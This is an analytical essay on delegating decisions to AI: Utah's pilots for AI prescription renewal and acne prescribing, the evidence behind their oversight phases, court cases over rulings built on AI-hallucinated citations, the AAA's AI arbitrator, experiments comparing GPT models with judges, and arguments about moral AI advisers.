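1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
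2. The system looks in Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. The system asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If the case is complex, conflicting or worrying, it escalates to a physician.

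Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Every renewal carries a label showing that it came from an AI system, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- **First 250 patients.** A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Next 1,000 patients.** Renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
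- **All later patients.** Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

The system supports the decision for patient 250 and makes the decision itself for patient 251. A physician who discovers a wrong renewal two days later can still phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken two tablets. By the 3/n rule, 250 cases without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%, and 1,250 such cases would show that it is below 0.24%.

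Press reports disagree about whether doctors check every case in Utah's AI prescription pilot. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. But in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were still in the loop. Both accounts fit the agreement, but for different phases. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, while Constantin described what the agreement allows later. Fierce Healthcare also wrongly described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, when the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

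### The early results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Of the escalated cases, physicians thought that 31% had been overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

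| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| The system recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| The system recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| The system escalated and the physician thought it was right to | 19 |
| The system escalated and the physician thought it was overly cautious | 9 |

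These figures are encouraging for a system at this stage, although the sample was small. They suggest that the software escalates too often rather than too seldom, which is the safer fault in a new system. The office's status report from about three months in, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

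The 97% is less impressive than it looks because a second physician saw a renewal only if the first had objected, so the second review could raise the approval figure but never lower it. Under this process, two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would produce a 99% approval figure. To find out how many renewals the first physician had wrongly approved, Doctronic would have had to send some of the approved renewals to a second physician too.

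### Why agreement doesn't prove safety

A physician and a machine can agree and both be wrong, especially when they rely on the same information. Doctronic's reviewers used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the patient on lisinopril truthfully reports a recent blood test but hasn't seen its worrying result, the system and the physician will probably both approve the renewal, and the case will count toward the 91%.

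The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, which needs high agreement to move to the next phase. They saw the system's recommendation before deciding, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI is dangerous either. In most of the cases where the first physician asked for more information, the second thought it unnecessary, and two careful doctors will often differ about a borderline case. An agreement rate of 91% might be poor if doctors agree with one another 99% of the time and excellent if they agree 88%. The office seems to recognise this, because *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies to report how often reviewers disagree with the AI and compare that with a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers.

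The IDx-DR trial avoided most of these problems because the specialists who graded the eyes had better images than the software and didn't know its answer. Utah could test renewals in a similar way. Independent physicians could read the full medical records of a few hundred patients, including recent blood tests, and decide whether to renew before seeing the system's recommendations. The state could then follow those patients for six months to see who came to harm. That would cost more than counting agreements, but it would reveal mistakes that Doctronic's reviewers couldn't see. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review of the results.

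The office also had little evidence that the pilot was helping anyone, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages. A complete evaluation would need to cover both risks and benefits, because a slightly riskier service could still be worth having if many of its patients would otherwise stop taking their drugs.

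### Pass marks

The Doctronic agreement's benchmarks include the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully, but the agreement doesn't set a passing score for any of them. The office must approve the move to the second phase, so it has to decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough. IDx-DR's makers, by contrast, had to commit to their targets before the trial.

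Utah did set agreement thresholds for its next pilot, in which Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The system must escalate if a patient shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania, or is pregnant. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's early results would miss the 98% threshold, even if the second physicians' approvals counted.

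A numerical threshold is harder to adjust to suit the results than a judgement made afterwards, and Doctronic's agreement should include one. But if reviewers must agree with the system in more than 98% of cases, they can disagree in at most four out of 250. If careful doctors differ from each other in one case out of 20, a faultless system would probably fail unless its reviewers withheld some of their doubts. It would be better to set a threshold for serious errors, as judged by reviewers who don't work for the company.

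The approval rate is an odd benchmark for safety. A system that approves more requests is more convenient and earns its maker more, but it may also be approving requests it should have escalated. The office states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that agreements leave companies with nothing to gain by escalating less. Yet Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs in response to the overly cautious escalations. That may well help patients, but it would also make the system somewhat different from the one the physicians had reviewed, so some of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

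### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board advises the state on who may practise medicine. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

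The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also told the board members that they should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

The state had a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension. While a physician approves each renewal, the pilot is a new way of preparing cases for a doctor, and stopping it would have ended the collection of evidence. The state's reply was much weaker on the board's main argument, which is about what happens once the physician no longer sees each case in time. The state could only promise that the system would have to show consistent safety before those phases began, and it measured safety mainly by agreement.

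The board may also overstate how carefully doctors review renewals. The office later noted in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary practices often handle renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review. If the machine replaces that process, the difference between the machine's review and the doctor's is smaller than the board suggests. It is unclear how much smaller, since the office acknowledges that precise national figures on the quality of doctors' reviews are scarce.

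In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and trainees, wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards to protect patients and preserve physician oversight, a milder position than the board's.

The dispute did change the pilot. The office set up a working group with the board, and two drugs came off the list. One was flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The other was butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The office also now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions before it can enter the second phase, whereas previously 250 in total were enough.

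The new rule is an improvement. Under the old one, the system could have qualified mostly by renewing allergy tablets and then begun renewing blood thinners on its own. The new rule still has a weakness, because it counts prescriptions rather than patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The law lets the office extend a pilot up to twice, by 12 months each time, but each extension requires a new decision.

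### What the system can't see

The critics' most specific complaint was that Doctronic renews drugs without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. In its May 2026 memorandum, the office accepts that this matters, most of all for long-term illness, which Doctronic treats.

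The office could require access to the record or a free video visit with a clinician, make Doctronic recommend these and ask patients who declined for their reasons, or make no change. It chose the second option, mainly because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah and may need the service most. It also pointed out that other parts of medicine work with incomplete information. For example, a pharmacist in Utah may give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

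That comparison is fair up to a point, but the memorandum acknowledges where it fails. An emergency refill is a temporary measure, and the pharmacist may know the patient and can at least see and talk to them.

The office also argues, less convincingly, that the full record would add little because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, and doctors commonly check the potassium and kidney function of patients who take it. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug on the list, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician's visit after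 about 90 days and current laboratory results.

These proposals suggest a better rule than any of the three options. The state could require a recent blood test before renewing any drug whose safety depends on one, and nothing extra before renewing an antihistamine. Patients without a regular doctor could still use the service for most drugs. The test would bring the patient with too much potassium to a physician's attention, which the patient's answers and past prescriptions would not have done.

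### Whose name is on the prescription?

Every renewal in Utah's pilots goes out under a licensed physician's name. The office says a physician approves each one, either directly or through the protocol that physicians have set for the AI system. In the later phases, therefore, the named physician may never have heard of the patient, and keeps formal authority over a renewal that the system actually decides.

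The Doctronic agreement doesn't quite support the office's answer to the responsibility gap, which is that this physician remains accountable and that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". In the agreement, the state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal and relying on the AI, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The promise is fair to the physician, but it makes the name on the prescription a weak safeguard.

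Responsibility then falls mainly on the company. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who lost kidney function after a bad renewal might have had to fight those terms in court before anyone considered the mistake. In its memorandum, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. IDx-DR's maker had voluntarily accepted liability for its software.

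The state has since addressed this from the start, in its contract for a newer pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for harm that results from the system's outputs. The company must also show the office its terms of service before it opens to patients.

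### From renewing to prescribing

That newer pilot began in the autumn of 2026 and is the first in which Utah allows software to prescribe a drug that no clinician has already chosen. Adults with acne send photographs of their faces to an app from Nolla Health and answer questions. The system then works out how severe the acne is and selects a treatment from a set of approved options. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot will run until 5 October 2027.

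Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one, because nobody has yet examined the patient or made a diagnosis. Utah has compensated by choosing acne, where mistakes do little harm. Most patients who get the wrong cream will have some irritated skin and a few more weeks of acne. The system may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and not isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes serious birth defects. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

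ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. In the state's own account, however, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly checks of at least 10% of cases. In both accounts, the system eventually decides autonomously.

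To leave the first stage, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and never miss a "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. The hard-stop rule is more useful because it measures a specific dangerous mistake instead of general agreement. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to full physician review.

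Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. This figure is just above the pass mark and has the same weaknesses as Doctronic's 91%, although an undetected mistake matters less with acne cream than with a blood thinner. Two other pilots had not begun by early October. August AI's system will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women.

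These pilots all depend on Utah waiving its own rules, but a state can't waive federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe such a drug. The Cures Act exemption seems unlikely to help Nolla, because its system analyses photographs of patients and, after the first stage, acts before a professional has seen its recommendation. Doctronic's system doesn't analyse medical images, but from its second phase onwards it would also act before a professional had seen its recommendation.

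So far the FDA has let Utah proceed, and the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. A state office is therefore deciding, one contract at a time, how much evidence these companies need. If the FDA treated the acne system as a new kind of diagnostic device, Nolla might have to test it as IDx-DR's maker did, with targets fixed in advance and dermatologists who examined the patients without knowing the software's recommendations.

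## When has a judge or arbitrator handed the decision to a machine?

In 2026, courts that suspected a machine had written a ruling asked who had made the decision as well as whether it was right. They asked who had decided because the law often leaves room for more than one answer, so most rulings can't be checked the way a dermatologist can check an acne diagnosis by examining the patient.

The clearest version of their test comes from a case about a human assistant. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls being that assistant as a trainee lawyer in South Africa in 1999. Milo's boss, Peter Reynolds, was arbitrating a commercial dispute (deciding it privately in place of a judge). Reynolds explained his views, Milo drafted the award (the arbitrator's ruling), and Reynolds revised it. The losing company learned about the draft from Reynolds's itemised bill and went to court,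 arguing that he had delegated the decision.

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator's trainee assistant would do substantive work. The court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The same test works if a language model replaces the trainee. An arbitrator may get help with research and drafting but must keep actual authority over the result.

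### An award built on invented law

The Quebec Superior Court applied much the same idea on 22 April 2026, in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the public health agency Santé Québec. The arbitrator had upheld a contract clause that set a time limit for claims. According to extracts from the judgment that the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) published in translation, nobody could find the article the arbitrator had cited, and the reference numbers given for court decisions led to unrelated cases. The court concluded that every authority supporting the arbitrator's reasoning was a hallucination, made up by an AI system.

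The side defending the award argued that the court needed to hear from an expert before concluding that the arbitrator had used AI. The court replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. It found that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision to AI and failed to review the result, so it annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

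The court said that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue.

The invented authorities show that nobody checked the citations, but they don't prove that the arbitrator didn't decide the case himself. He could have read the whole file, concluded that the clause was valid, and only then asked a chatbot for cases to cite. The court's second reason holds up better if that happened, because the invented cases were central to the reasoning and looking them up might have changed his mind.

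### Eleven discrepancies in Johannesburg

In the High Court of South Africa case *FJL v TGO* (2026), a father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer temporarily serving on the court, refused. In March 2026 the judge also ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal.

Shortly before three judges heard the father's challenge to that order, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the ruling. Some citations named a real case but gave the reference number of another. Some quotations included words from a different judgment. The ruling cited one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs, but no such case existed. Both sides' lawyers agreed that the mother's counsel hadn't supplied the incorrect references.

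One of the three judges, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the Lubbe case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She thought that it would be improper to ask him in private and that he was entitled to a hearing before anyone decided the question. She referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, partly because it is unclear how South Africa's judicial discipline system applies to acting judges.

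Opperman then considered the school order afresh, using real law, and reached the same result as the acting judge. Her two colleagues also upheld the order but declined to discuss AI. "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent," Opperman wrote. She said she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker.

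She also looked at practice in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, and found no reported case in which a judge had let generative AI determine the outcome. Judges there may generally use it for summaries, research, editing and help with drafting, if they verify its output. An English appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, has said he used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and found it "jolly useful".

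Her distinction between an assistant and a decision-maker is sound, but the permitted uses still allow a machine to influence the result considerably. An incomplete summary of the evidence can mislead a judge, just as an incomplete summary of a medical record can mislead a doctor.

The evidence of delegation was weaker in Johannesburg than in Quebec, because most of the cited cases existed and a careless person can copy the wrong reference number. The remedies also differed. Three judges could reconsider the school order, so the father got a human decision regardless of how the original order was made. The Quebec court was reviewing whether the arbitration had been fair, and it sent the parties to a new arbitrator to decide the dispute.

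### How much invented law is too much?

India's Supreme Court has a much stricter rule. Opperman quotes its July 2026 judgment in a banking case, where the court said that a ruling based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Higher courts must set aside such a ruling even if the invented material did not affect the result.

The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it doesn't test whether a judge delegated the decision. It voids a ruling that a judge spent a week on and wrote entirely herself if she trusted a lawyer who cited one invented precedent. If a machine wrote the whole ruling and the judge only signed it, the ruling still stands under this rule as long as every citation is real. Applying the rule in a case like *FJL v TGO* could also have meant months more uncertainty for two children over an order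 that three judges thought was right.

Similar mistakes keep appearing in South African hearings over people's jobs. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that a Labour Court halted the disciplinary hearing of three municipal employees in July because the hearing's chairperson had apparently relied on hallucinated legal authorities. In October, Broughton (2026, *South Africa*) described a labour commissioner who had cited a nonexistent judgment when allowing six former Post Office workers to pursue unfair dismissal claims.

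South African judges openly use AI for some tasks. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, mentions one who had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments. The judiciary's policy on AI use was still a draft in October.

### Suing the judge

A Nevada litigant tried to hold a judge personally liable for allegedly delegating a decision to AI. In 2023 Judge Mari Parlade had denied five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions in his divorce case together, because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said his motions did include the heading, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that the judge had relied entirely on AI and never looked at the result.

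A federal court dismissed Phillips's lawsuit on 12 August 2026. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought wasn't a judicial act. The court disagreed because issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge and the dispute was about a case before that judge. It didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she had.

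Under the ruling, a litigant who suspects that a judge delegated a decision to AI therefore has to appeal and can't claim damages from the judge, but the delegation itself isn't made lawful. There is a good reason to protect judges from such claims, since judges who feared a lawsuit from every losing party might stop ruling against rich or aggressive ones. But a litigant whose judge did hand over the decision may never be compensated for the delay and expense of getting it corrected.

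Phillips's evidence was also very weak. A hurried clerk or an ordinary text search that distinguishes capitals from small letters could have missed the heading, but a language model would probably have recognised it.

### Delegation without mistakes

Invented citations exposed the reliance on AI in the Quebec and Johannesburg rulings. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such obvious errors. The question will become more pressing as AI tools get better at checking citations against legal databases, because an arbitrator could then delegate more and leave less evidence of it.

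Two arbitrators with identical cases could issue almost identical awards even if only one of them exercised any judgment. The first might read the file for three days, decide who should win, have an AI system draft the award and correct two paragraphs. The second might upload the file, skim the draft for ten minutes and sign. If the system produced the same draft for both and the first arbitrator's corrections were minor, a court that saw only the awards couldn't tell which arbitrator had exercised judgment.

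Evidence about how the arbitrator worked would help more than the text of the award. The losing company learned about Milo's draft from Reynolds's bill. A bill could also show that an arbitrator spent half an hour on a 900-page file. Software logs could show when the arbitrator opened each document, what instructions they gave the system and how much of the draft survived. Milo mentions that an American court has ordered the disclosure of an expert's prompts. Getting such disclosure from a judge would be harder because judges' deliberations are confidential, but an independent inspector could examine the logs without showing them to the parties.

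Courts could also require decision-makers to record a provisional view, with reasons, before they see a machine's draft. They might still abandon a correct view when the machine's answer differed, as some of the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did, but the record would show that they had considered the issues themselves.

### A risk score in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge saw a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high risk, and the judge openly mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

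Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had produced it. Cox (2026) notes in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that the developer withheld its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score if it doesn't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must support the sentence with reasons independent of the score. Reports containing a score must also warn judges of its limits, including its reliance on data about groups.

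A judge could follow this rule and still let the score change the sentence. Suppose a judge is inclined to give a defendant four years, sees "high risk" and gives six. The seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record might justify six years, so the judge can cite them as independent reasons. Nobody reading those reasons would know that the score had added two years. The judge in Loomis's case later said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but that is hard to verify, perhaps even for the judge.

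Under the rule, defendants at least learn that a score exists, whereas the parties in Quebec and Johannesburg were not told of any AI system that may have been behind their rulings. A defendant who knows about the score can point out if it relies on someone else's old conviction.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs a large share of private arbitration in the United States, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* says the system initially handled only low-value construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Such disputes don't require anyone to judge whether a witness is lying. Gowling WLG says the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with the help of arbitrators.

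The account by the law firm Dechert gives roughly this sequence:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system identifies the claims and writes a summary of the case, and both sides check it for accuracy.
3. A human arbitrator with training in the tool joins the case, after a check for conflicts of interest.
4. The arbitrator evaluates the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to write a legal analysis and a draft award.
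5. The arbitrator revises the draft, issues the final award and takes responsibility for it.

The best feature of this design is the second step, in which the parties check the summary. They know the dispute better than any reviewer and have strong reasons to complain about errors. If the summary says a builder finished in June instead of April, the builder will object. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that parties often feel an arbitrator didn't understand their arguments, and this step lets them find out before the decision whether they were understood. However, they don't check the legal analysis, so if the system misreads a contract clause at the drafting stage, only the arbitrator is there to notice.

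It also matters when the arbitrator gets involved, because an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft is more exposed to automation bias than one who has already studied the dispute. In Dechert's account, the arbitrator evaluates the case before the system drafts anything. In the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, however, the system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts the award, and the arbitrator then reviews it. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* also puts the draft before the human review.

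The AAA says that no case is "decided solely by AI", and formally the system only provides decision support. The parties have agreed to its role, as they had to Milo's. But the South African appeal court added that an assistant may never take over the decision, so consent to a drafting tool doesn't excuse an arbitrator who signs without thinking. Parties who wanted a machine to decide alone would have to agree to that openly, and the law would have to allow it.

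The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These could make arbitration worthwhile for a small contractor with an unpaid bill of $10,000. But the AAA doesn't appear to have published results from real cases, such as how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts or how many errors they miss. Those figures matter especially if most of the savings come from arbitrators spending less time on each case. The AAA could collect them by giving some arbitrators old cases, where nobody's money is at stake, with deliberate mistakes in the drafts.

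### Language models against judges

Several experiments have compared language models with real judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction of a general who had supported an army that committed atrocities.

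The experiment varied two things. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The general was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. His later behaviour was supposed to be legally irrelevant. When the precedent supported the conviction, these shares upheld it:

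| Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the students mostly followed precedent whoever the defendant was, while the judges were much harder on the unrepentant general. The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the percentages are rough. GPT-4o also had to work from summaries of the longest documents, and judges could legitimately decline to follow the precedent.

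In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had already decided. The injured passenger had $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

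Which state's law applied depended on where the court was. A Wyoming court had to use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

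This time, sympathy for either side had no clear effect on the judges. They seem to have disliked the cap, which they should have applied in 46% of their cases but applied in only 31%. In one version, a South Dakota court should have capped a sympathetic passenger's compensation, but only 18% of the judges who saw it did so. The others may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time.

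These results weaken the argument that human judges apply the law more reliably than machines. But they don't show that GPT-5 would make no mistakes as a judge. The 200 runs covered eight versions of one case, so they are far from 200 independent tests. GPT-5 also received neatly prepared facts and all the relevant law, whereas a trial judge may have to work out which of two drivers is lying. And neither experiment tested a judge who reviews a machine's draft, the arrangement courts are most likely to adopt.

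Posner and Saran are unsure that the judges were wrong. South Dakota's vague standard gives judges discretion, and some may have used it to reach a result they could defend. The long tradition of legal realism holds that judges depart from strict rules for moral and practical reasons, and that this can help the law develop and keep public support. The supreme courts of fourteen American states have struck down caps like the one in Kansas. Those rulings might not have happened if every judge had applied such caps as mechanically as GPT-5 did.

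But departing from the law harms people too. The driver in the accident case would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 personally, and was entitled to the cap if the law provided one. A defendant who doesn't know how to appear remorseful, or whose expressions the judge misreads, may also be better off with a machine that isn't influenced by sympathy. People who value mercy, including defenders of role-reversible judgment, will see that as a defect.

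### When the judge doesn't know what is right

Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks both sides of this debate overlook normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. A judge can know all the facts and still be unsure whether fairness should outweigh a strict rule. Cox uses this uncertainty to criticize a leading argument for human judges and another for machines.

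The argument for human judges is that people can explain their decisions and machines can't. Those who make this argument want an "aligned" explanation, one that matches how the decision-maker actually reached the decision, not just a plausible justification. Cox replies that honest, rational judges often can't give one either.

In an invented case, a tenant facing eviction files an appeal two days late. The judge thinks it 60% likely that she ought to enforce the deadline strictly and 40% likely that she ought to excuse a harmless delay. She rates hearing the appeal as a small wrong of 1 if strictness is right, and refusing to hear it as a serious wrong of 10 if leniency is right. The expected wrong is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for hearing the appeal and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for refusing, so she hears it.

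Her written opinion will probably defend leniency, though she thinks strictness is more likely to be correct. The opinion doesn't describe how she reached her decision, although she has good reasons for hearing the appeal and isn't hiding a prejudice. People who accept such opinions from judges can't reject machines merely because a machine's stated reasons may differ from its internal workings.

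The argument for machines is that people are entitled to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means. A machine's builders usually have to set its objective in advance. If they share the judge's doubts and simply pick the rule that seems more likely to be right, the machine will enforce the deadline against every tenant, however much the tenant stands to lose.

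Picking one rule can also violate dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is better on one view and no worse on any other. Suppose that giving the tenant an extra week to move out is better on the lenient view and makes no difference on the strict one. The judge should grant the week, but a machine that applies only the strict view has no basis for doing so.

Engineers could instead program the machine to weigh both views, as the judge did. They would have to choose the percentages and how serious each wrong is, and it is unclear how to compare a wrong under one moral view with a wrong under another. Judges face the same difficulty, but they don't all resolve it the same way, and one judge's bad estimate doesn't decide every eviction in the country. Language models complicate Cox's point, because nobody gives them a simple formula for deciding cases. Even so, GPT-5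 consistently gave the answer that strict law-following required in the accident case.

Cox's second argument seems stronger than her first. GPT-5's perfect score makes it the better judge only if judges should always follow the law as the experimenters defined it, which legal realists dispute. Her first argument shows that human opinions are poor evidence of how judges think. But opinions also show which law a ruling relies on, and Opperman stressed that other people must be able to find and check that law. An appeal court can check it whether or not the stated reasons actually led the judge to the ruling, and it can do the same with a machine's reasons.

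Her first argument also implies that courts will have difficulty telling whether a judge exercised independent judgment. If even an honest judge's opinion can leave out how the judge reached the decision, a well-written opinion can't show that the judge made it without deferring to a machine. Notes the judge made before seeing a machine's draft would be better evidence.

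## Should people let machines settle moral questions?

An appeal court can check a person's or a machine's ruling against the law, but many moral decisions have no such text to check them against. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and told that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

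An AI system could take any of three roles here. As an adviser, it would help the surgeon reason, perhaps by pointing out that one patient has waited six years. As a predictor, it would forecast what he or the public would choose after calm thought. As a decider, it would choose the patient, and he would operate. Researchers can test only the predictor against what people choose, because those choices may be wrong and so can't show whether advice or a decision is right.

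### An adviser that starts from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about animals has no time to find out how each farm treats its hens, so she picks eggs by the picture on the box. An artificial moral adviser would help her in four steps:

1. She tells it her values, or it works them out by asking her questions.
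2. It gathers the relevant facts.
3. It ranks her options by how well they fit her values.
4. She decides whether to take the advice.

The design adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact, has no interests or passions at stake, and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the adviser's verdicts depend on the user and take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

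A cruel user would therefore get efficient help in acting cruelly. Giubilini and Savulescu would prevent this with "moral filters", basic limits such as never advising anyone to steal, which a panel of experts would choose. They accept that the filters would sometimes block good advice, since a starving person may be right to steal food.

A machine adviser can be useful even when the user rejects its advice. Suppose a man believes he should always do the most good he can, and the machine tells him to give away half his income. He might decide that a third is enough, or that he doesn't hold that principle after all. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and judgments reflective equilibrium.

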